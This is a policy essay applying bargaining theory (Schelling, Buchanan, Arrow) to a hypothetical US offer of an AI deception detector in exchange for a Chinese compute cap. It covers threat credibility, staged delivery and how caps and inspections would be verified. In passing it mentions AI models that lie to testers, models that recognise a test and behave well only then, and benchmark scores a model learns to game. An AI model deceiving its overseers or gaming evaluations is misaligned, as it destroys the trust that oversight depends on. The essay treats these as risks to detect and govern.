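In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a disaster wipes out both companies' future profits, so both have good reason to avoid one, though the laggard may be less worried than the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause the development of superintelligence or race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both think that losing control would be much worse than losing the race, both pause out of self-interest. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

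In some cases, however, the leader pauses because it expects to win even with more precautions, while the laggard races because it thinks a small chance of overtaking is worth the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence that people behave this way. Participants' choices of unsafe development depended on their position in the race and on how the game had gone so far, and falling behind made unsafe development more attractive. Participants' general attitudes to risk didn't significantly predict their choices once position and history were taken into account. These were exploratory analyses of a simplified game, and governments may behave differently.

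A laggard like this would need an incentive to pause, and alignment knowledge is a risky one to offer. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a method that cut the 15% risk would make racing more attractive to both states. The leader would do better to offer knowledge the laggard can use while it pauses, such as a way to make its existing models more reliable, than to offer a method that mainly makes its next, more powerful model safer to build.

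## Whether a threat to withhold safety knowledge is believable

If the United States offers China the deception detector in exchange for a compute cap, it is also threatening to withhold the detector if China refuses. Carrying out that threat would also leave Americans more exposed to accidents at Chinese laboratories. The better the detector is at preventing these accidents, the more the United States wants Chinese laboratories to use it, and the less reason Beijing has to believe that Washington would withhold it over a failed negotiation.

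### The Samaritan's dilemma

Economists have studied a version of this problem in charity. In a 1975 essay, James Buchanan imagined a Samaritan who wants to help someone in need but also wants that person to work. Sescon's *The conditional altruist and the Samaritan's dilemma* reproduces Buchanan's table, in which each person ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the Samaritan's ranking listed first.

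| | Recipient works more | Recipient works less |
|---|---|---|
| Samaritan helps | 4, 3 | 3, 4 |
| Samaritan doesn't help | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

The Samaritan does better by helping, whatever the recipient does. The recipient can see this, so he works less and gets his favourite outcome. He would work more if he believed that help depended on it, because he would then get a payoff of 3 rather than 1, but he has no reason to believe it.

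In the AI case, sharing the detector corresponds to helping, and accepting the cap to working. The United States would most like to share the detector and get the cap, but it would rather share without a cap than leave Chinese models as dangerous as they are. China can therefore refuse the cap and still expect the detector. The analogy is imperfect because Buchanan's recipient goes to work if he gets no help, whereas China might keep racing without the detector. A believable threat could still succeed, but only if China would rather have both the detector and the cap than neither.

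Buchanan thought that Samaritans needed the courage to refuse. According to a column in ProMarket, he argued that the pain of refusing could be worthwhile once the recipient began to work, but feared that people had become too "soft" to bear it. An American president who withheld the detector would be accepting a higher chance of a disaster in the United States, which is a better reason to give in than the Samaritan's distress at watching someone go without.

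Sescon argues that the dilemma arises only when help replaces the recipient's own effort. In one example, a farming household that receives more food than it lacks cuts its work from four hours a day to two. If it instead receives a small tractor and training, and has spare land to use them on, it works eight hours a day. Similarly, a detector that replaces weeks of slow testing could help China race faster. But a method for retraining deceptive models that takes weeks to run would hardly help a laboratory that refused to slow down, so the United States could give it away with less fear of speeding up the race.

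### Schelling on threats and commitments

The economist Thomas Schelling spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, beginning with the Marshall Plan. He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he kept seeing there how a negotiator can gain power by giving up freedom of choice.

Some threats only tell the other side what the threatener would do anyway, as may be the case when a country promises to fight if attacked. A driver who threatens to ram any car that won't give way is making a different kind of threat, because once the other driver has refused, ramming only wrecks both cars. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that someone making such a threat "has no incentive to carry it out either before the event or after".

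The driver can bluff, or he can make a *commitment*, which means changing his own incentives in advance, where the other side can see it. In Schelling's example, a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. This can fail if the seller finds the third party and pays him to cancel the bet.

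Commitments are also fragile because both sides want to undo them once a threat has failed. If China refuses the cap, it still wants the detector, and the United States may still want China to have it. Chinese officials will therefore look in advance for any excuse Washington could use to give in, and Schelling points out that every visible loophole weakens the threat.

### A test for a one-time offer

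Whether Washington needs such a commitment depends on the quantities in the earlier formula. Sharing cuts the risk of a disaster by *d*, but the leader loses a competitive advantage worth *c*. A disaster would do the leader harm *H*, and the rival's restraint is worth *r* to the leader. If the rival refuses the trade, the leader can withhold the knowledge and get 0, or share it anyway and get *dH − c*. If the rival accepts, the leader gets *dH − c + r*.

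The leader prefers withholding after a refusal only if *c > dH*. It prefers the trade to withholding only if *c < dH + r*. A one-time conditional offer is therefore both believable and worth making only if

*dH < c < dH + r*

Suppose sharing cuts the risk of disaster by 4 percentage points, the leader would lose 100 in a disaster, and the restraint is worth 3. Then *dH* is 4, and *c* must be between 4 and 7.

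| Competitive cost *c* | Leader's gain from sharing for free | Leader's gain from the trade | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 5 | The leader would share anyway, so the threat is empty |
| 5 | −1 | 2 | The threat is believable and the trade worthwhile |
| 8 | −4 | −1 | The leader should withhold even if the rival accepts |

The range for *c* is always *r* wide. Asking for a larger concession raises the upper limit, so the leader can trade more sensitive methods and still benefit, but it does not make an empty threat believable. If the United States wants only incident reports worth 0.5, *c* has to fall between 4 and 4.5.

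China also has to believe that it will get the method after accepting. *Insights from ‘The Strategy of Conflict’*, a discussion of Schelling's later book, observes that a successful threat requires little of the threatener, who never has to carry it out, while a successful promise has to be kept. When *c* is 5, the United States gains 3 from the cap and then loses 1 by handing over the method, so it would rather get the cap without handing over the method. When *c* is 2, it would gladly keep its promise, but its threat isn't believable. A one-time offer with a believable threat therefore needs something to make the promise believable too. China's ability to lift the cap could do this, although in Stafford and Trager's model such an exchange may last only when the leader is neither too far ahead of its rival nor too close to it.

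China can only guess at *c*, though the test treats all these numbers as known. Let *q* be the probability China assigns to the United States withholding the method if China refuses, *v* the method's value to China and *k* the value China loses by making the concession. Accepting gives China *v − k* and refusing gives it *(1 − q)v*, so it should accept if *q* is at least *k/v*. If the method is worth 4 and China would lose 3 by accepting a cap, it must think the threat is at least 75% likely to be real. If China only has to supply incident reports, at a loss of 1, 25% is enough. A doubtful threat may therefore win small concessions, but the United States can also lose a good trade if China wrongly thinks it is bluffing.

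### Why protective knowledge gives weak leverage

An alignment advance that protects people without making models more powerful has a high *dH* and a low *c*. Sharing it is worthwhile even if the rival offers nothing in return, so it is a poor bargaining tool. The detector in the main example cut the risk by five points, so *dH* was 5. That was more than the competitive loss of 3, so the threat to withhold it was not believable.

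This changes some of the earlier results. Bargaining over the detector seemed better than free sharing if China was more than 44% likely to accept the cap, but that assumed the United States would withhold the detector after a refusal, even though withholding it would leave the United States 2 worse off. If China expects the United States to share the detector anyway, the chance of acceptance could be close to zero. Combining knowledge with a threat to throttle trade has the same problem. China was expected to accept a limit that left it 10 worse off because refusing would lose it 7 in trade and knowledge worth 4. If it expects to receive the knowledge anyway, refusing loses it only the 7 in trade, so it should refuse.

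*Capability spillover* raises *c*, which makes a threat to withhold a method more believable. It also makes the method more valuable to China. A training method that makes models both safer and much more useful might have a *c* of 6, which is inside the range. The United States has the most leverage with methods it has real misgivings about sharing, as long as the spillover isn't so large that no available concession would make up for it.

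The United States can't avoid this problem by adding something valuable to a harmless method. Suppose a detector with a *dH* of 4 and a *c* of 1 is packaged with training software that adds 4 to the competitive cost and nothing to safety. The package has a *c* of 5 and seems to pass the test. But if China refused the trade, the United States would still do best to share the detector alone, for a gain of 3, which is more than the 2 it would get from trading the whole package for the cap. The package helps only if nobody can separate the protective part from the rest.

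American officials can also weaken the threat by what they say about alignment research. The Center for American Progress has proposed a declaration that would call such research a public good to be shared openly. A government that joined it would be suggesting that its *c* was low, and Beijing could quote the declaration to any American negotiator who threatened to keep a method secret. A negotiator who stressed the spillover instead would make a more believable threat, but might also make it harder for American scientists to share anything with Chinese colleagues.

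### Reputation in repeated dealings

The test covers a single offer, and the two countries will probably negotiate over many. Schelling explains that a negotiator can refuse to give way because giving way would change how the other side judges it in later talks. An insurance company can threaten to sue over a minor accident more convincingly than a driver can, because the company has to think about all its future claims.

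Suppose *dH* is 4 and *c* is 3, so withholding costs the United States 1. If standing firm makes China 20 percentage points more likely to grant a concession worth 3 in each of the next five negotiations, the expected gain is 3. Withholding is then worthwhile, provided the United States doesn't have to do it too many more times to show that it is firm. The gain is also lost if the missing detector contributes to a catastrophe, since a reputation for firmness would be little use afterward.

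For the threat to work, China has to see the refusal as a policy. Schelling notes that a negotiator can pledge its reputation only if others can observe both the original demand and the outcome. If American researchers explain the detector at an informal workshop a month after the talks fail, Beijing will learn that American refusals don't last. A change of president could have the same effect, because the new administration might not care about its predecessor's reputation.

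Schelling also suggests dividing a large threat into small ones. A donor that threatens to end all its foreign aid may not convince anyone, because ending it would hurt both sides, but it can cut the aid slightly after each misuse of funds. The United States could likewise release its safety research in monthly updates, each depending on China's compliance with the cap that month. If sharing ten updates gave the United States a net benefit of 1, skipping one would sacrifice only 0.1 and show China that the United States was serious.

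If everyone knew which update would be the last, the threat to withhold it would be empty, and the threats to withhold earlier updates could then fail one by one, working back from the last, as payments can in Stafford and Trager's model. Alignment research has no obvious final update, which makes this less likely. Monthly updates are less suitable for an urgent fix, because the United States might not want to leave a known fault in Chinese models for even a month.

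### Laws that tie officials' hands

A US president's threat to withhold the detector is believable if he has no power to share it. Schelling observes that American officials are in a stronger position abroad when a law fixes their terms and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it. Congress could ban the transfer of listed alignment methods to China until inspectors had confirmed a compute cap. Congress's Wolf Amendment has similarly barred NASA since 2011 from spending money on bilateral projects with China unless NASA first meets special conditions.

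Congress often lets the president waive such restrictions on national security grounds. A waiver in this law would be the kind of loophole Schelling warns about, since preventing a Chinese AI disaster would be a strong reason to use it. Without a waiver, American engineers might break the law by helping a Chinese laboratory stop a model that was already attacking American networks. A narrow exception for emergencies would prevent the worst cases, though China might then wait for an emergency.

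Congress would also have to stick to the threat. Its members represent people whom a Chinese accident could hurt, so they have much the same reason as the president to give in, though they would do so more slowly. The third party in the house-buyer's bet, by contrast, doesn't care who gets the house.

Another way to make refusal believable is to hand the decision to an agent, which Sescon counts among the usual remedies for the Samaritan's dilemma. Schelling's ideal agent has a salary or reputation that depends on carrying out the threat and bears no responsibility for the damage that follows. An export-control office comes fairly close to this, because its officials are more likely to get into trouble for approving a transfer than for blocking one. This would be an uncomfortable way to manage a risk of catastrophe, because the person deciding would not have to worry about the outcome.

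Any such rule needs a clear trigger. Schelling doubts that a union could convincingly refuse to go below $2.07½ an hour, but thinks it could stand firm on a principle such as cost-of-living increases. "No methods without inspections" would similarly be easier to defend than a particular number of computing operations. The punishment has to be visible too. In 1950, the agency running the Marshall Plan announced that it would adjust countries' aid according to their policies, but it hadn't settled what each would otherwise receive, so nobody could have checked whether it had cut anything. Chinese officials would likewise be unable to tell that they had been denied a method they had never heard of, so Washington would have to tell them roughly what they were missing.

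China can also make it hard for itself to back down. If its leaders publicly swear never to accept a cap in exchange for safety methods, and Congress forbids sharing those methods without a cap, neither side can give way. Chinese models then run without the detector, even if both governments would have preferred a compromise.

### When one side doubts the danger

China will concede little in exchange for protection against a danger it doesn't believe in. If the Center for American Progress is right that Beijing thinks its own laboratories are under control, Chinese officials may regard a detector as a minor convenience. In Schelling's account, sincere disbelief is one of the best defences against a threat, provided the side making the threat notices the disbelief before committing to it.

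Disbelief in the danger can also make the threat more credible. Chinese developers who see no danger may not install the detector, so the United States gains less by giving it to them. Suppose only half of them would use it, so that *d* is 2 points and the range for *c* runs from 2 to 5. A method with a *c* of 3 now passes the test. The threat is then easier for China to believe, but China also has less reason to care about it.

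Washington could try to convince Beijing that the danger is real. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, told the Center for American Progress that honestly showing what Americans have observed and what they are doing about it is "a huge way to influence China". China might then offer more for the detector. But good evidence of deception, such as a record of how researchers caught a model lying, also reveals part of the method.

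Doubts on the American side strengthen the threat more directly, because its credibility depends on what the officials in charge believe about *H* and *d*, even if they are wrong. An official who thinks Chinese power is far more dangerous than a Chinese accident will find it easy to withhold safety knowledge. In September, Bessent dismissed a pause, saying "We can't pause" because China wouldn't. If an administration that talks like this refused to share safety knowledge, Beijing might well believe it. Schelling mentions that a negotiator can pretend to underestimate how much carrying out a threat would hurt him, so that the other side expects him to carry it out by mistake. An official who really underestimates the risk doesn't have to pretend, but he may also turn down trades that would have made the United States safer.

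### When the rival can threaten to stay unsafe

If the United States cares a great deal about the safety of Chinese models, China can use that concern as leverage. Schelling describes a man who knocks on a door and threatens to stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10. He is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. Schelling also cites the term *coercive deficiency* for a department's tactic of deliberately spending its annual budget too early, so that the government has to give it more.

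A Chinese laboratory could do something similar by deploying a poorly tested model in banks or power stations and leaving the United States to decide whether to help. Suppose this raises the risk so much that the detector would reduce it by 8 percentage points instead of 4. The range of *c* in which an offer is believable then rises from 4–7 to 8–11. The United States could credibly have withheld a method with a *c* of 5 before, but now the method is worth giving away.

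Buchanan's *passive* version of the Samaritan's dilemma is similar. His Samaritan would rather not help someone who is working, but will help someone who isn't, so the recipient has a reason to stop working. Sescon compares the Samaritan's position to facing a ransom demand. In an extreme case, China could demand payment for accepting help. If a method has a *dH* of 4 and a *c* of 1, the United States would benefit from paying anything up to 3 to have Chinese laboratories use it.

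An open threat to remain unsafe would be a reckless tactic for the Chinese government, since its own banks and power stations would be the first to suffer. The Center for American Progress points out that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. Like the American threat to withhold safety knowledge, this threat would be hard to believe because carrying it out would hurt whoever made it.

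But China can put pressure on the United States to help without making a deliberate threat. A laboratory that deploys early because it is racing creates the same pressure, even if nobody believes it would harm itself on purpose. American officials would keep more leverage by making an offer before a risky deployment than after it.

### Who controls the knowledge

Companies usually own safety methods, so the American government may not be able to decide whether China gets one. Once a company publishes a method, the government can no longer withhold it. American export rules generally exempt technology that is already public. When those rules restricted strong encryption software in the 1990s, supporters of one program, PGP, printed its source code in books, shipped the books abroad and scanned them back into computers.

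Washington can stop a company from selling a model more easily than it can stop the company's researchers from explaining an idea. In 2026 the government applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of GPT-5.6, according to the Center for American Progress. To keep a method out of a paper, the government would probably have to classify the work, buy it, or persuade the company not to publish it.

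Companies already keep some safety information to themselves. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that they report results on alignment benchmarks but don't make standard claims about safety that outsiders could cleanly check. It is hard to tell whether a good score reflects a safer model or one that has learned to do well on the test. A Chinese laboratory that reads such a score learns that an American company may have a useful method, but not how the method works or whether it works at all.

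OpenAI and Anthropic also tried to control what independent auditors could publish about their safety, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), which summarises a Reuters investigation. Anthropic acknowledged approving reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended its cuts as protecting confidential information. Companies can evidently keep secrets when they want to, but they do it for their own reasons. A company might publish a method during the government's negotiations to attract researchers or reassure customers.

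American policy also favors both secrecy and openness. IFP wants to extend the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage, and recommends better protection against the theft of model weights. It also wants companies to publish more about the risks of automating AI research, and Congress to require openness about incidents and risk management. These aims are compatible if companies disclose what went wrong without explaining how they fixed it, but that may be difficult because a useful incident report often includes the fix. Before the September talks, Washington also suggested asking American and Chinese laboratories to share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. If the laboratories did this directly, the government would have even less to withhold.

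A company's threat to withhold safety knowledge may still be more believable than its government's, because the company would bear only part of the harm from a Chinese disaster. Suppose the harm is 100 to the government and 20 to the company. A method that cuts the risk by 4 percentage points is then worth 4 to the government and 0.8 to the company. If sharing it gives up a competitive advantage worth 3, the government gains from sharing even without a deal, so its threat is empty. The company gains only with the cap, which is worth 3, so its threat passes the test. The company resembles Schelling's ideal agent, who doesn't bear the consequences. Rival American companies could make believable threats to each other for the same reason. Washington could use this by leaving the decision to the company, but any deal would then also need the company's consent.

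Knowledge can leave a company without its consent. California, where many of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Trade-secret law protects documents and code better than it protects an engineer's sense of which approach works. A rival may also copy some of a model's good behaviour by *distillation*, training its own model on that model's answers. IFP wants the government to help companies prevent distillation, mainly to protect capabilities, but the same measures would make withholding safety knowledge somewhat more effective.

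Chinese researchers can also find a method for themselves. AI should speed this up, since models can already do some alignment research, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028, according to IFP. Leaks and rediscovery may leave a threat just as believable, because they reduce both what the United States gains by sharing and what it loses, but they make the threat less frightening. If a method is worth 4 to China, and China has an even chance of getting it soon without a deal, it should give up no more than 2 in exchange. Washington will therefore usually have the most leverage soon after an American laboratory makes a discovery, though officials may not yet know whether the method works.

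## Writing the terms: valuing, delivering and checking each side's part

Chinese officials can't judge how strict a compute cap the deception detector is worth until they have examined it, and by then they may not need to accept a cap to get it.

### Arrow's information paradox

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) describes a paradox in the demand for information. A buyer doesn't know what information is worth until he has it, and by then he has got it for free.

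Patents avoid the problem within one country, because an inventor can publish an idea and sue anyone who uses it without paying. But no court could stop a Chinese laboratory from running an American detector in its own building. Arrow doubted that even good laws could fully protect information, since using it reveals part of it and employees take it with them when they change jobs.

He thought buyers might judge information by the average value of similar information in the past. Suppose half of American methods are worth 6 to China and half only 1. China would then give up at most 3.5 for the next one, so it would refuse a cap that meant losing 4, even for a method worth 6. American negotiators would also be tempted to offer the poor methods and keep the good ones. Once China noticed, it would offer no more than 1.

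Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, argues that a buyer can know beforehand whether information is relevant. A Chinese laboratory knows roughly what it would gain from a working detector. Its remaining doubts are whether the Americans have one and whether they will hand over all of it. This makes the problem easier, because China can test what the Americans can do without learning how they do it.

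The order of delivery matters too, because disclosure can't be undone, while restraint can end any day. If the United States hands over the detector first, China can take it and lift the cap. If China keeps to the cap for a year first, the United States can find a reason not to deliver the detector.

### Ways to hand over a method

American engineers could demonstrate the detector without explaining it. They would build one in advance for an open-weight Chinese model, so neither country would have to reveal a secret model. Chinese testers would run the model on 400 questions, half of which it answered falsely, and send the Americans only its activations, so that they couldn't find the false answers by checking the facts. If the Americans picked out 180 of the 200 false answers and wrongly flagged only 10 honest ones, China would know that the detector catches about 90% of such lies.

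It still wouldn't know whether the detector catches lies that a model tells without being told to, which are much harder to collect for a test. The demonstration would also reveal that such a detector is possible, so a Chinese laboratory may look harder for its own and then offer less for the American one.

Delivery in instalments limits what either side can lose. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) analyses a game in which players lose something by disclosing information. Disclosure in that game has to be gradual and open-ended, with later disclosures compensating players for their earlier losses. Suppose the detector is worth 4 to China, and China loses 3 by spending a year under the cap. If the United States delivers a quarter of the detector after every three months of restraint, China repeatedly gives up 0.75 and then receives 1. If the United States fails to deliver, China has lost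 only 0.75.

Knowledge doesn't divide evenly. The main idea behind the detector may fit on one page, and good engineers might work out the rest from it. The United States could more easily spread out delivery of the code, the records of cases where the detector fails, and new versions for new models.

Delivering knowledge in instalments also requires a believable threat to stop. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives a two-stage example in which only the sender sees the result of something like a coin toss at each stage. The sender reveals the first result and threatens to hide the second if the receiver misbehaves, although by then both would benefit from revealing it. The threat works only because the sender can commit to the whole plan before the game starts. The United States would need a similar commitment to make a believable threat to withhold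 an instalment when sharing it would make Americans safer.

The leader could also adopt Stafford and Trager's cutoff date and hand over all its research up to a certain day. Every January, for example, American laboratories could release all their alignment research that was more than a year old. This would make it harder to offer only the poor methods. To show that they hadn't edited the files, the laboratories could give China a *hash* of their research records each month. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file but doesn't reveal its contents. China could check the released files against the codes a year later. This would expose tampering, but not research left out of the records.

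A third party could hold the method in *escrow* and release it once inspectors certified that China had done its part. The escrow agent could also test the method and tell China how well it worked, which avoids Arrow's paradox if both countries trust the agent. Such an agent would be difficult to find, because it would need engineers who could judge frontier research and enough security to keep out two of the world's best intelligence services.

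An AI system might eventually do some of this work. IFP describes "AI inspectors" that would examine sensitive material, give the shortest useful answer and then lose their memory of the material. But both countries would have to trust the inspector, and they are trading alignment research because they can't yet fully trust AI systems.

Escrow solves the problem of who goes first, but China can't deposit next year's restraint with an agent. It could instead deposit something it would forfeit by leaving the deal early, such as money held in a third country. The deposit would have to be large to matter to a government that thought it was about to win the race.

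Simultaneous disclosure suits trades of knowledge for knowledge. Each country sends the other encrypted files, and both then release the keys in small pieces, so that neither gets far ahead. They could exchange incident reports or safety tests this way. The method doesn't help with a compute cap, which takes months to deliver, and it can't guarantee that the files are worth reading.

### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitments

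In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) study an ideal arrangement in which players reveal information only to others who have bound themselves to use it in an agreed way.

Their example is a dispute over territory. Country 1 proposes a division without knowing whether Country 2's army is strong or weak. A strong Country 2 could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover which of two places is its weak point. Country 1 could then attack there, so Country 2 may refuse inspection. If Country 1 thinks Country 2 is probably weak, it offers too little and the two go to war. Inspecting a Chinese data centre poses a similar problem, because an inspector who counts the chips may also learn how to sabotage the cooling.

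DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is to let each player choose a commitment device, such as a computer program, that can read the other player's device before acting. Country 2's program reveals the country's secrets only to a program that will make a fair offer and not exploit the weak point. If it meets any other program, it reveals nothing and punishes the other side. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that with such devices the players can reach any feasible outcome that each expects to be at least as good as being punished.

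This would also solve Arrow's paradox. China's program could read the detector, work out its value and accept a cap that caused China a loss of half that value, but it couldn't use the detector in any other way. It would accept a loss of 3 for a detector worth 6, and a loss of 0.5 for a detector worth 1.

Two programs that each check what the other will do before acting could keep checking each other forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by giving each program a small probability *ε* of cooperating without checking. A player who cheats can then gain at most *u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)*, where *u* is the largest payoff in the game. If *ε* is 1%, that is about 2% of *u*.

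Governments don't meet the assumptions that each player can see the binding rules that will govern the other's behaviour, and that players can refuse to disclose something but can't lie about it. An American president can't show Beijing a program that will determine American policy in 2029, and Chinese engineers who have read the detector's code can't commit to forgetting it. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that today's institutions and AI systems are neither transparent enough nor able to make such commitments.

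One suggestion is that future AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies would read each other's code and report only what their owners had agreed to disclose, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything more. Escrow with an AI inspector would be a crude version of this.

### Checking a compute cap

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed terms for the rival's side. Its draft treaty, written by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty's limits are much stricter than any China would accept in exchange for a detector, but it spells out how each country would check the other.

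The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and further training of existing models above 10²³. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer has to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs need no approval. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, so the draft would ban another training run of that size.

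To enforce these limits, the two countries would track chips, measuring computing power in units of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip introduced in 2022. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each country would register its clusters within 120 days, update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so cheating with a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would be slow.

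By the same arithmetic, breaking the looser 10²⁶ cap in the American offer would take about 11,700 H100s running for 100 days. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. American satellites could therefore probably find a site that broke the cap in 100 days. A site that took a year would need only 3,200 chips and might escape notice. Breaking a cap of 10²⁴ would take only 117 chips for 100 days, so a stricter cap is much harder to check.

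Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as the cap is lowered. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. If those were all H100s, a secret project could exceed the 10²⁶ cap in 100 days with about 1% of them.

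New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of those chips. But China is developing its own supply chain, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, so American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as data centres.

A cap also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year. At that rate, after two years a Chinese laboratory could get the results of a 10²⁶-operation run from about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, which 1,300 H100s could perform in 100 days. To keep the same effect, negotiators would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level, and inspectors would have to look for much smaller sites.

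MIRI's draft deals with this by restricting research into better training methods, but the restriction could interfere with the trade. The draft bars countries from sharing banned research, which could include a training method that makes models both safer and much more capable. The detector would probably be allowed.

### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors also have to know what the declared chips are doing. MIRI's draft allows cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of declared work to see whether the results match. It also lets inspectors require slow connections between chips, because training needs much faster communication than running a finished model. If these measures don't provide enough assurance, the operator has to switch the chips off.

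The technology for subtler checks is at an early stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), published in November, uses the electric current that a chip draws to check what its operator says it is doing. The measurements come from an Nvidia H200, but a real inspection would have to cover thousands of chips whose owner might be trying to disguise the signal. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record everything that enters or leaves a cluster without requiring the two sides to trust the same chips. It provides evidence about declared computers only and does not address undeclared ones. IFP considers none of the main verification technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people worldwide work on them.

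Rerunning even a small sample of jobs could be a powerful check. If inspectors rerun 300 randomly chosen jobs and every result matches, they can be about 95% confident that the operator has misdescribed fewer than 1% of its jobs. However, 1% of the work of 100,000 H100s over 100 days is about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is well below the 10²⁶ cap but more than eight times MIRI's limit, so inspectors enforcing the stricter limit would have to check many more jobs.

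### Checking an inspection right

Inspectors can already count chips and read serial numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as currently deployable, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It isn't yet feasible to run the most demanding audits, which would combine short-notice visits with destructive tests of hardware and constant monitoring for deception.

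Under MIRI's draft treaty, a country that suspects a secret site can request a *challenge inspection*. Once the governing council approves it, the host has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and foreign officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. Each country can face up to 20 such inspections a year. The host could not move 10,000 chips unseen in a day, but it could delete files and switch the machines to harmless work.

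The larger weakness is that the council initially has two members, the United States and China, and acts only by consensus. China could therefore veto an inspection of its own data centre. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that nobody has ever used one.

A veto does less damage in an exchange than in a permanent treaty, because the United States can respond by withholding the next instalment. The terms could count a refused inspection as a missed month of restraint, whatever the reason. China might still have good reasons to keep foreigners out of military data centres, as Russia did at some of its nuclear sites. MIRI's draft allows more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive facilities. This is sensible, but it also means that a party planning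 to cheat would know where to hide violations.

### Checking a duty to disclose

If China promises to report AI incidents, an incident that it hides looks the same to the United States as no incident. The promise is easiest to check when an incident has an outside victim. Hugging Face, for example, knew that something had attacked it and could have asked why no report had arrived. If a model lied to its testers inside a laboratory, there would be no outside victim to ask about a missing report.

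The United States would also be asking for more than it requires at home. California and New York both have frontier AI safety laws, but IFP says neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July attack.

Scher lists 28 ways to check whether a country is doing forbidden AI research, and several could also help check disclosure. Laboratories could keep records of their tests and show them to inspectors on request. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign a statement that they know of no unreported incident. Such statements would be easy to collect, but Scher thinks they would be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Full-time auditors, like those that American regulators have stationed at nuclear power plants since 1978, would provide better evidence but would be much less welcome.

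Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective ways to detect secret projects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A Chinese engineer who reported a secret project to foreigners would risk much more than their job, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

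A duty to disclose research would be the hardest to enforce, because important research can be done with too few chips for satellites to detect. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide.

### Whether the leader is holding back

The laggard also has to worry about cheating. The United States could deliver a working detector and keep a better one for itself. In Stafford and Trager's model, a bargain can collapse if the laggard can't tell whether the leader has no discoveries to share or is refusing to share them.

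MIRI's draft contains a fairly strong check on hidden training methods, although its purpose is to stop progress in capabilities. In any training run above 10²² operations, developers may use only techniques from an approved list, and inspectors from both countries verify this in the code. Chinese inspectors would therefore see any secret alignment method an American company used in such a run, whether or not China had given anything in return. This gives a company that wants to sell its methods or keep them secret a good reason to oppose mutual inspection of training code.

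The list wouldn't reveal a better detector, because it covers only methods that change a model's parameters, and a detector just reads the model's activations. China would need auditors inside American laboratories, interviews with researchers, or access to their records to look for one. It could also adapt Scher's proposal to test models for unexplained gains in capability. If American models were much more honest than the delivered methods could explain, the United States might be hiding something. But the difference could also come from better training data, or from a model recognising the test and behaving well because of it.

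Automation could make such cheating easier or harder to catch. When AI systems do the research, inspectors can monitor them more closely than would be acceptable with people. But a company can easily copy those systems and run them somewhere else.

The terms should require the detector to achieve a specific result, such as catching at least 90% of the lies in an agreed test. China can verify that, but it probably can't verify that it has received America's best detector. American companies could also agree to use the delivered version on their own models. They could still run a better one alongside it, but they would have less reason to deliver something useless.

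### An exchange in four stages

Suppose the two governments agree to trade the detector for a 10²⁶ cap, inspections and incident reports. They could start with things that are easy to give and check.

| Stage | The United States delivers | China delivers | How they check | What each loses if the other stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
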